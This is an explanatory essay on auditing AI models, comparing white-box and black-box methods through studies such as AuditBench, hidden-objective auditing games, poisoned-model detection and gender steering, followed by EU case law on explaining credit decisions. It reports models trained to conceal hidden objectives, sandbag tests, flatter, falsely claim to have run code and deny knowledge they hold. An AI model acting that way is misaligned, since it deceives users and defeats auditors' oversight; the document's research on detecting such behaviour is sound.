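Casper and colleagues begin with the weaknesses of queries. Auditors choose inputs by guessing what might go wrong. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also test the whole product at once, so a model that gives dangerous answers may look safe because a separate filter blocks them.

The paper then claims that white-box access allows stronger tests, better interpretation and fine-tuning. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

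The stronger tests are adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a system fail. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would bring the model closer to failure, instead of trying changes at random. Some black-box attacks estimate the same gradients from many queries, which takes far more work. An auditor with internal access can also attack the activations directly by adjusting the numbers in a middle layer until the model fails. A model that withstands this should also withstand many inputs that nobody has thought of.

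The claim that white-box attacks work better than black-box ones is most convincing for image models, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted this way, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including prompts written by hand. They argue that the two kinds of attack find different failures, since white-box methods often produce gibberish that no person would think to try. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking an open model with white-box methods and then using the same text on the closed one. An auditor without the closed model's weights can do this too, so some of the benefit of white-box methods doesn't depend on access to the model under audit.

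One argument for internal access is that interpreting a model's internals can show what the model has learned, and even that it lacks some knowledge or ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries can turn up examples but can't show that it never happens. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers.

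If a classifier fails to find the information, that shows only that classifiers of that kind could not find it. The model's later layers may still be able to use it. A capable model will also nearly always encode a political view that the user has stated, so the test would seldom give the reassuring result of a failed classifier.

The claim about fine-tuning is that it lets auditors find abilities that a model has but normally refuses to use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training on harmful examples can undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out what someone who stole it, or a customer with the same access, could make it do. This requires the least skill at interpretation, because the result appears in the model's outputs.

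Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor needs, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence of how it behaves, and considers when auditors need more.

### An auditing game with four teams

In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model and ask teams to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's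 weights, while the fourth could only send queries.

The result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears, because the three successful teams also had the training data. A team that can search the data may find traces of the objective without examining the model's internals, so the game does not show how much each kind of access helped. Only one team was limited to queries, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain the outcome.

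In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Games like these are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test around such an agent. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to form an emotional bond with them, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

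Each behaviour has four versions, making 56 models in total, which combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of discouraging the model from admitting it. One teaching method used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. To discourage confessions, Sheshadri and colleagues elicited some, rewrote the replies without the admissions, and trained the model on the new versions. The stricter method also penalised the original confessions.

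The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under audit and add to that model's standing instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten candidates for the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that one of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

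The table shows success rates over all 56 models for nine of the configurations. Petri is a program that holds test conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default agent) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries and transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
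| Prefilling with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues a passage with no chat format. The versions with generated prompts have a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, based on a hint from the agent, and return all the replies together.

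The other four white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. Their value depended on how the researchers trained the audited model. The next table compares the default agent with the average of all five white-box tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
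| Conversations | Rewritten replies | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Rewritten replies and penalties | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Rewritten replies and penalties | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, and each beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any class of model. Even where white-box tools worked, the black-box tools with generated prompts worked better.

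That doesn't settle which kind of access is more useful, because the tools differed in other ways. The agent could follow up a suspicion by giving the prompt generator a hint. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always read activations from the same 50 general prompts, at a layer the researchers had chosen. A behaviour that none of those prompts called for might never have appeared in the activations.

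The model that flatters Anthropic researchers fits this explanation. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the flattery. In the versions without penalties, the agent used user sampling and generated prompts to find it in 15 of 16 runs when the model was taught with documents and 14 of 16 when it was taught with conversations. The model kept generating messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to test.

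The most successful tool, text completion with generated prompts, also had an advantage that it might not have in a real audit. It succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviours from documents, where continuing a document resembles the training, but did much less well on models taught with conversations. Real faults seldom come from training on thousands of documents that describe them. The white-box tools may have had an unrealistic advantage too, since all the behaviours came from brief extra training.

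On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why evidence may not help the agent using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. They showed individual outputs to a language model that already knew what the behaviour was and asked whether each would lead an auditor towards it. Several tools that looked useful in tests without the auditing agent did not improve the agent's success rate when it used them.

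In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have chosen anyway. Automatically generating many prompts solved these problems, which explains how text completion went from no benefit to the best result in the study without any new access to the model.

Other tools led the agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the default agent almost never asked about. With Petri, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, that one model defers to users even when they are wrong. But it discovered another model's strong concern for animal welfare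 in 37 runs, down from 60.

Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. On the models that were otherwise easiest to audit, this tool reduced success by 11 points. The measure of usable information is never negative, so it could not have predicted that a tool would reduce success.

The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It had the same trouble with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic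 over a conversation, the agent took this for sycophancy.

In another case, the same kind of clue was enough. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. In the version taught with documents and without penalties, the default agent found this in 1 run of 16. It succeeded 8 times with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the black-box tools. The agent had an obvious question to ask next after seeing "regulation", unlike after seeing "input and output formats".

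The audits also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, the model wrote the user's next message after finishing its own reply. An automatic scan detected this from the transcripts alone, but the researchers needed the training data to explain it. On average, 11.2 percent of the examples for the stricter training method had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

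### Stroke models and a script

Prediction models with a fixed list of inputs are much easier to query than chatbots. In their earlier work on simulated patients, described above, Liu and Yang found that access to the model's weights added nothing measurable once the auditor had a calculator. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) studied models trained on real patients, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries.

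They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, one for each of these flaws:

- The model underestimates the risk for one group of patients.
- It reverses the effect of a known risk factor, so that the factor seems to protect patients.
- Its estimate jumps up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

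The first flaw lowered the predicted log-odds of death by 1. For a patient whose correct risk is 21.5 percent, the average in the later group, the flawed model would predict about 9 percent.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could run code that queried the models for predictions, but it couldn't see their weights. Its instructions described the kinds of problem to report without mentioning that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

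Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent tests. Liu and Yang also wrote a script for this task that, like Astra, used only predictions, and it found all 24 flaws. The script's task was easier because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

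The main weakness was how many other problems Astra reported. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60 percent of those failed. Most of the failures described something in the model that was too small to pass, typically a step of 0.15 in log-odds, which would move a risk of 21.5 percent to about 24 percent. Another 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model at all. Astra also reported more problems for clean models than for flawed ones, averaging 17 against 10. A hospital that received such a list would have to test every item, which it could do with further queries.

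Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights only for the two neural networks without flaws. With the weights, Astra's surrogate models matched the networks' predictions about as well as before, with an R² of 0.951 instead of 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights therefore added little to Astra's description of a network, but a test on networks without flaws can't show whether weights would have helped it find the flaws in the others.

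Reading the weights better would have let Astra describe the models' patterns more accurately, but no form of access to the models could show which patterns were true of patients and which were noise. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent for randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### An audit of poisoned language models

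Auditors can also learn a lot by querying a language model if they have something to compare it with. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models poisoned during fine-tuning to insert particular content when doing one kind of task. For example, a model might name the same place whenever it writes a short verse. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content, but can query the original model as well as the fine-tuned one.

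The method first gives both models the same texts, drawn from 141 kinds of task, and compares the probabilities that they assign to the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero if the models agree. The method picks the three tasks with the largest average D, collects replies from both models, and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the original's.

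Sun and colleagues tested a method that looks for a poisoned task by comparing two models' token probabilities. On 216 poisoned models, it worked well across a range of settings, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. When they gave the auditor both models' weights, comparing activations did not find the poisoned task more reliably than comparing probabilities. The method needs slightly more than strict black-box access, because many interfaces return only text. But the probabilities of the five most likely tokens were enough, and a developer can provide those without revealing weights or activations.

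### Bias that steering found first

The strongest evidence for internal access comes from a narrower audit, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), which tested whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race. The usual black-box test changes a word, such as "male" to "female", and compares the results. It can miss a model whose decisions depend on subtler signs of gender rather than on that word.

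Cyberey and colleagues removed the explicit signs from the text and changed the activations instead:

h′ = h − ρ·u + λ·v

Here v is the model's direction for gender, and u is v scaled to length 1. The number ρ is how far the activation already points in that direction, so subtracting ρ·u moves it to a neutral position. The researchers then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and fitted a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope measures how much the model depends on gender.

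In one task, models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. Llama 3.1 8B seemed almost unbiased when the researchers changed the stated gender, but steering produced a much larger effect. To check whether this effect was real, they went back to black-box testing and gave the applicants first names instead of a stated gender. The table shows the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks. The last column uses only names given almost entirely to girls or almost entirely to boys.

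| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

A slope is not quite the same quantity as a difference between two groups, so the direction and rough size matter more than the exact values. For Llama, the results with names confirmed most of what steering had shown. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the usual test had even given the wrong direction.

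The results with strongly gendered names also show that an auditor could have found the bias without access to the model's internals. Steering showed that the ordinary test had missed something, and a better set of inputs then confirmed it. A regulator needs that confirmation to show that real applicants get different results, because steering can push the activations further than most applications would. When the researchers included less strongly gendered names, the difference for Llama shrank to 0.5 points.

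Steering had one clear advantage over names in that it came closer to changing only gender. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much each of the other facts in an application, such as credit history, contributed to the decision. Steering changed these contributions by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

The results on race are harder to interpret. Models used a short quotation to decide whether to convict a defendant in an invented criminal case. With Saul-7B, a model for legal work, replacing standard English with African American English raised the conviction rate by about 3 points. The effect estimated by steering was 20 points, but it fell below 5 when the steering direction was computed from other texts. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered the rate by 15 points. The researchers did not check the steering result on more inputs, as they had in the credit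 test, so an auditor could not tell which number describes the model's treatment of real defendants.

On university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering does not always produce an alarming result. The remaining evidence against relying on queries comes from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which found that black-box audits can miss a narrow hidden loyalty but did not test white-box methods.

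### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

An auditor can also use fine-tuning to look for hidden habits, which is different from Casper and colleagues' idea of recovering dormant abilities. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the observation that a model should relearn a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They train it on a few hundred obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small, random share of the available weights. Their measure is

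R = (score after training a share of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. An R close to 1 suggests that the behaviour was already there. Training too many weights hides the difference, because then any model can learn the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues made five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour that appeared when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. The researchers couldn't distinguish the two models using ten kinds of black-box attack, including prefilling, but they could for all five behaviours by training 5 percent of the weights. This method also distinguished seven models with AuditBench behaviours from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviours clearly.

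The more interesting tests used faults that had arisen on their own. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that triggered this fault, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviors. Gemma 3 27B can express distress after several exchanges with a user. It needed fewer weights to learn to do this from the first message than to learn to answer in Greek.

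Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, so these comparisons depend on good controls. As a control for distress, Kane and colleagues also tested two other models that don't normally express it, and both needed more weights to learn it. To use the method, an auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it. Nobody has yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

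Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but it doesn't have to reveal any weights. Some companies already let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. Such an interface would be enough for this test if it had an option to limit how many weights the training changes.

### Access and tools

In these experiments, internal access helped most when the auditor could already name what to look for. Steering requires texts that express gender or race, and limited fine-tuning requires examples of the suspected behaviour. Suitable questions include whether a credit decision depends on gender, whether a model has a tendency that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and whether a model has information that it denies having. In an example that Cywiński and colleagues chose for its clarity, a model refused to admit that it knew the user's gender, while its activations pointed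 strongly to "female".

Auditors who don't know what they are looking for have gained more from large numbers of varied prompts than from internal access. For models with a few dozen inputs, auditors can find most large faults with queries and a calculator, and they need the weights mainly for repairs. None of these experiments showed that a fault was absent, which is the most ambitious aim that Casper and colleagues set for interpretation.

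In AuditBench, the tools limited auditors more than the access did. With the same access to the model, generated prompts raised the success rate of text completion from about 35 to 58 percent, a larger gain than white-box tools achieved on any class of models. The agent could use the white-box tools' output only after several rounds of filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may get more out of the same evidence, and Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models now available, so the results are a poor guide to how much white-box access would help a current auditor.

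Whatever tools they have, auditors still can't steer or fine-tune a model through an ordinary chat window. Casper and colleagues warn that outside researchers will also struggle to improve white-box methods if they can't use them on the models that matter. Researchers can work on open models such as Llama or Qwen instead, but the resulting methods may need new tuning for a closed model, and its developer may be the only one able to do it.

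Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used. AuditBench suggests that auditors should also report how often those methods find planted faults. On its hardest class of models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent. If an auditor with that record reports no hidden behaviour, the report is weak evidence that there is none, even if the auditor had full access to the weights.

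## What a person affected by a decision can use

A person whom a lender has turned down has a single decision to examine and usually no access to the model behind it, while an auditor can query a model thousands of times. EU law gives that person a right to an explanation, but not to the model itself. A phone contract costing €10 a month led to the leading case on what the explanation must contain.

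### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer called CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her finances too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires this for fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

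The agency told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected it from saying more. A federal court ruled in 2019 that the information about weighting did not explain her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so, although the agency had added nothing to its explanation.

CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list had four items:

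- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. The court had good reason to want such a check, because the agency had sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, while the operator had refused her for poor credit. The explanation apparently did not describe the assessment the operator had used.

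The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can use their GDPR right to contest the decision. A complex formula alone isn't enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), and left the Vienna court to decide whether it was. The Court added that a company can't avoid explaining a system by pointing to its complexity.

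The word "actually" matters as much as the preference for plain language. It is the legal counterpart of faithfulness, because a clear account of a different calculation would not satisfy it. The Court held that if the agency had made two calculations with different results, it must explain the difference to CK.

The judgment rejects only the "mere communication" of a formula, so a company may still send the formula along with an explanation. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, goes further than the judgment when it concludes that companies need not, and should not, disclose the underlying algorithm. The Court also did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and CK has no general right to everything on it.

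### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person receives. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it.

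A formula or a file of weights can go to an official while the person affected gets a plain explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, calls this procedure a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to see how an agency weighs their data.

Data Protection Report lists several questions that the judgment leaves open, including which authority is responsible for a company that operates worldwide, whether that authority can keep the secret safe, and whether its staff could understand what they receive. It is also unclear what a company owes if its own developers don't fully understand how the model reaches decisions. A counterfactual would partly solve this last problem, because the company can find one without understanding the network, by changing the inputs and watching the output, though the search may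 take time.

### Rulings since the judgment

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to warn the credit industry's representatives that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that each explanation must deal with the individual case. In April 2025 a Bavarian regional court asked for more detail than the CJEU had. According to the headnote of LG Bayreuth (2025), a credit agency must explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and it cannot refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

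The fullest account of what an explanation should contain comes from a case against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. As PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports, a bank turned down an application for a €5,000 loan in 2018 after SCHUFA sent it a score of 85.96 percent. The bank treated that score as a sign of significantly increased to high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must tell the applicant:

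- which kinds of data it used, and whether they included the neighbourhood
- why those data help to predict repayment
- how the factors rank, starting with the most influential
- how changes in individual data would have altered the score

SCHUFA may keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret. The court ordered the regional data protection authority to act but let it choose the measures. The court also allowed an appeal. The applicant had complained to the authority in October 2018, and the ruling came seven years later, too late to help with that loan.

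Other rulings have narrowed the right. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ordered an explanation because such scores could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The supreme court overturned the order because nobody had established that an automated decision had affected him. Customers may find this hard to show, since a shop can leave an option off the payment page without saying that a score was the reason.

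On the same day, the court ruled that the general statistics an agency feeds into its scoring algorithm are not personal data in themselves and overturned an order to hand them over, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. A person may thus learn which of their own data an agency used without learning the statistics the agency used to interpret them.

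EU law is still changing. The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and Data Protection Report notes that a national court has already asked the CJEU to interpret it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

### A credit score with three numbers

A simple example shows what different kinds of disclosure are worth to an applicant. Suppose that a second invented lender scores applicants with this formula, where income is in tens of thousands of euros:

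log-odds = −1.0 + 0.8·income − 1.5·missed payments

The log-odds measure how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender approves anyone with a value of 0 or above. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments gets −1.0 + 2.4 − 3.0 = −1.6 and is refused. The value would be 1.4 with no missed payments, or 0 with two missed payments and an income of €50,000. Either change would have led to approval, so the lender could truthfully offer either as a counterfactual explanation.

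The table compares three things this applicant might receive. The last row would apply if the lender had used a large neural network instead of the formula.

| Disclosure | What the applicant can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The formula and the data entered into it | Recalculate the score, spot wrong data, find every change that leads to approval, and argue that missed payments count too heavily | Whether the formula predicts repayment well for people like them |
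| "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" | Dispute the record of missed payments, or wait until it is clear | What happens if only one of the two payments is wrong, and how much income counts |
| The weights of a large network | Very little without help | Which data the lender entered, and what any of the numbers mean for this case |

The applicant can learn the most from the formula. Dividing 1.5 by 0.8 shows that one missed payment cancels out €18,750 of income, which the applicant might reasonably call excessive. They could not work this out from the counterfactual.

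The sentence about missed payments could also mislead an applicant who can prove that one of the two payments arrived on time. Correcting that record would raise the log-odds only to −0.1, so the lender would still refuse. The applicant would then need just €1,250 more income to be approved, but the sentence doesn't mention income.

With the network's weights, the applicant would need a helper who could run the model and find counterfactuals by trying different inputs.

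The CJEU objected to complex formulas, and this one is short enough for many people to use. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA also announced a simpler score in April 2025, with twelve published criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion has a fixed number of points, so consumers will be able to add up their own scores. The Wiesbaden court asked why SCHUFA needed to keep its older scores so secret when it was about to publish the new method in full.

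### Do people do better when they see the workings?

People who can follow a formula may still fail to notice when it gives a bad answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw how the model worked, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

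People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see this figure corrected the mistake less than people who could not. A difference this large would arise by chance alone about three times in a thousand. The table compares this result with those the researchers got from other set-ups.

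| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the workings on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants received a warning about unusual flats | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

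The last two experiments suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. People recovered once something made them look at the flat first. A one-line warning was enough, which is encouraging for anyone who designs explanations.

Pricing flats is a long way from contesting a refusal. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, came closer in a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals:

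- The algorithm had the wrong data. It counted a debt collection case that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- The algorithm relied on a single fact. It refused someone with an income of £180,000 purely because of recent debt collection.
- The algorithm ignored a relevant fact, an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. People in the table's first column saw all the data available to the algorithm but not how it used them. People in the second saw the factors it considered, their importance and their direction, with averages for past applicants. People in the third saw all of that and the exact decision rule. The table leaves out the fourth kind, which listed only the factors and their importance. Its results were between those in the first two columns or close to them.

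| Result | Available data | Factors and importance | Factors, importance and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on a single fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Judged all decisions correctly, on average | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% | 76% |

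People who saw the exact rule were less likely to object to a bad one than people who saw only the data, yet they felt more confident. About 85 percent of them could name the most important factor, compared with 67 percent of those who saw only the data. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that seeing the rule encouraged people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of whether the rule was sensible, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

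The study supports the earlier finding but is not an exact replication, because it used a different task and different explanations. Its results also depend on how it defined a mistake. It counted a refusal as wrong if its own simplified model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who thought that recent debt collection justified a refusal, whatever the applicant's income, would have scored badly for holding a defensible view. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than having none.

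Neither study tested telling applicants what would have changed the result, which is what the CJEU recommended. The studies give a good reason not to send applicants the workings by default, but they don't show that this alternative works better.

Even people with legal training may struggle to understand explanations of a decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a credit decision, including feature attributions and counterfactual-style examples. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, but an applicant might turn to experts like these for help.

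### Several true explanations

Even a clear explanation can leave out the reason an applicant most needs to know. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this is likely whenever the company and the applicant want different things. A developer looking for errors in its own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a complaint would rather give one that nobody can dispute.

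The bank can usually choose among many counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues used a standard dataset of German credit applicants with 20 facts about each person. With an ordinary black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. All of these are true of the model, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one a bank should send.

A bank could promise to tell applicants the smallest change that would reverse its decision, but which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures size. The applicant above would also be approved with one missed payment instead of two and an income of €31,250. The table shows the total change under two measures. Both count each missed payment as 1, but one counts income in units of €10,000 and the other in units of €1,000.

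| Change that leads to approval | Size with €10,000 units | Size with €1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €50,000 | 2 | 20 |
| No missed payments | 2 | 2 |
| One missed payment and an income of €31,250 | 1.125 | 2.25 |

The smallest change is the mixed one in the first case and removing both missed payments in the second, and neither choice of unit is wrong.

Feature attributions give the lender as much freedom to choose its explanation. A common method compares the applicant with a reference group and multiplies each difference by its weight in the formula. By choosing a different group, the lender can change the main reason for a refusal without changing its model or lying. If the group has an average income of €60,000 and one missed payment, the applicant's income contributes 0.8 × (3 − 6) = −2.4 and the missed payments contribute −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5, so the main reason is low income.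 If the group has an average income of €35,000 and no missed payments, the contributions are −0.4 and −3.0, and the main reason is missed payments.

Bordt and colleagues found similar disagreements in practice. Four attribution methods gave different results for which facts mattered most in a prediction about one person's income. In another test, two models gave the same answer in 94 percent of cases, but the explanations for those shared answers could be quite different. The explanations of a medical model that was 96 percent accurate looked much like those of a model trained on random labels.

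Choosing which factors to disclose does the most harm when it hides something unlawful or embarrassing. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes as well as income, and the applicant would have got the loan with either a higher income or an address across the river. The lender can mention only income. The applicant will then probably try to earn more, when it would have been better to complain about discrimination. The Wiesbaden court's order partly guards against this, because it requires SCHUFA to state whether it used neighbourhood data and to rank all the factors instead of picking one.

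A surrogate model covers every case, so the company has less choice about what to disclose. But a surrogate can still be wrong about a particular applicant, even if it matches the original model as closely as those in the stroke-model audit did.

### Reasons written by a language model

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can also have it write the explanations. An explanation written this way will be fluent and specific to the case, but may leave out what drove the decision. Cywiński and colleagues, for instance, studied models that based their advice on the user's gender but answered that they didn't know it.

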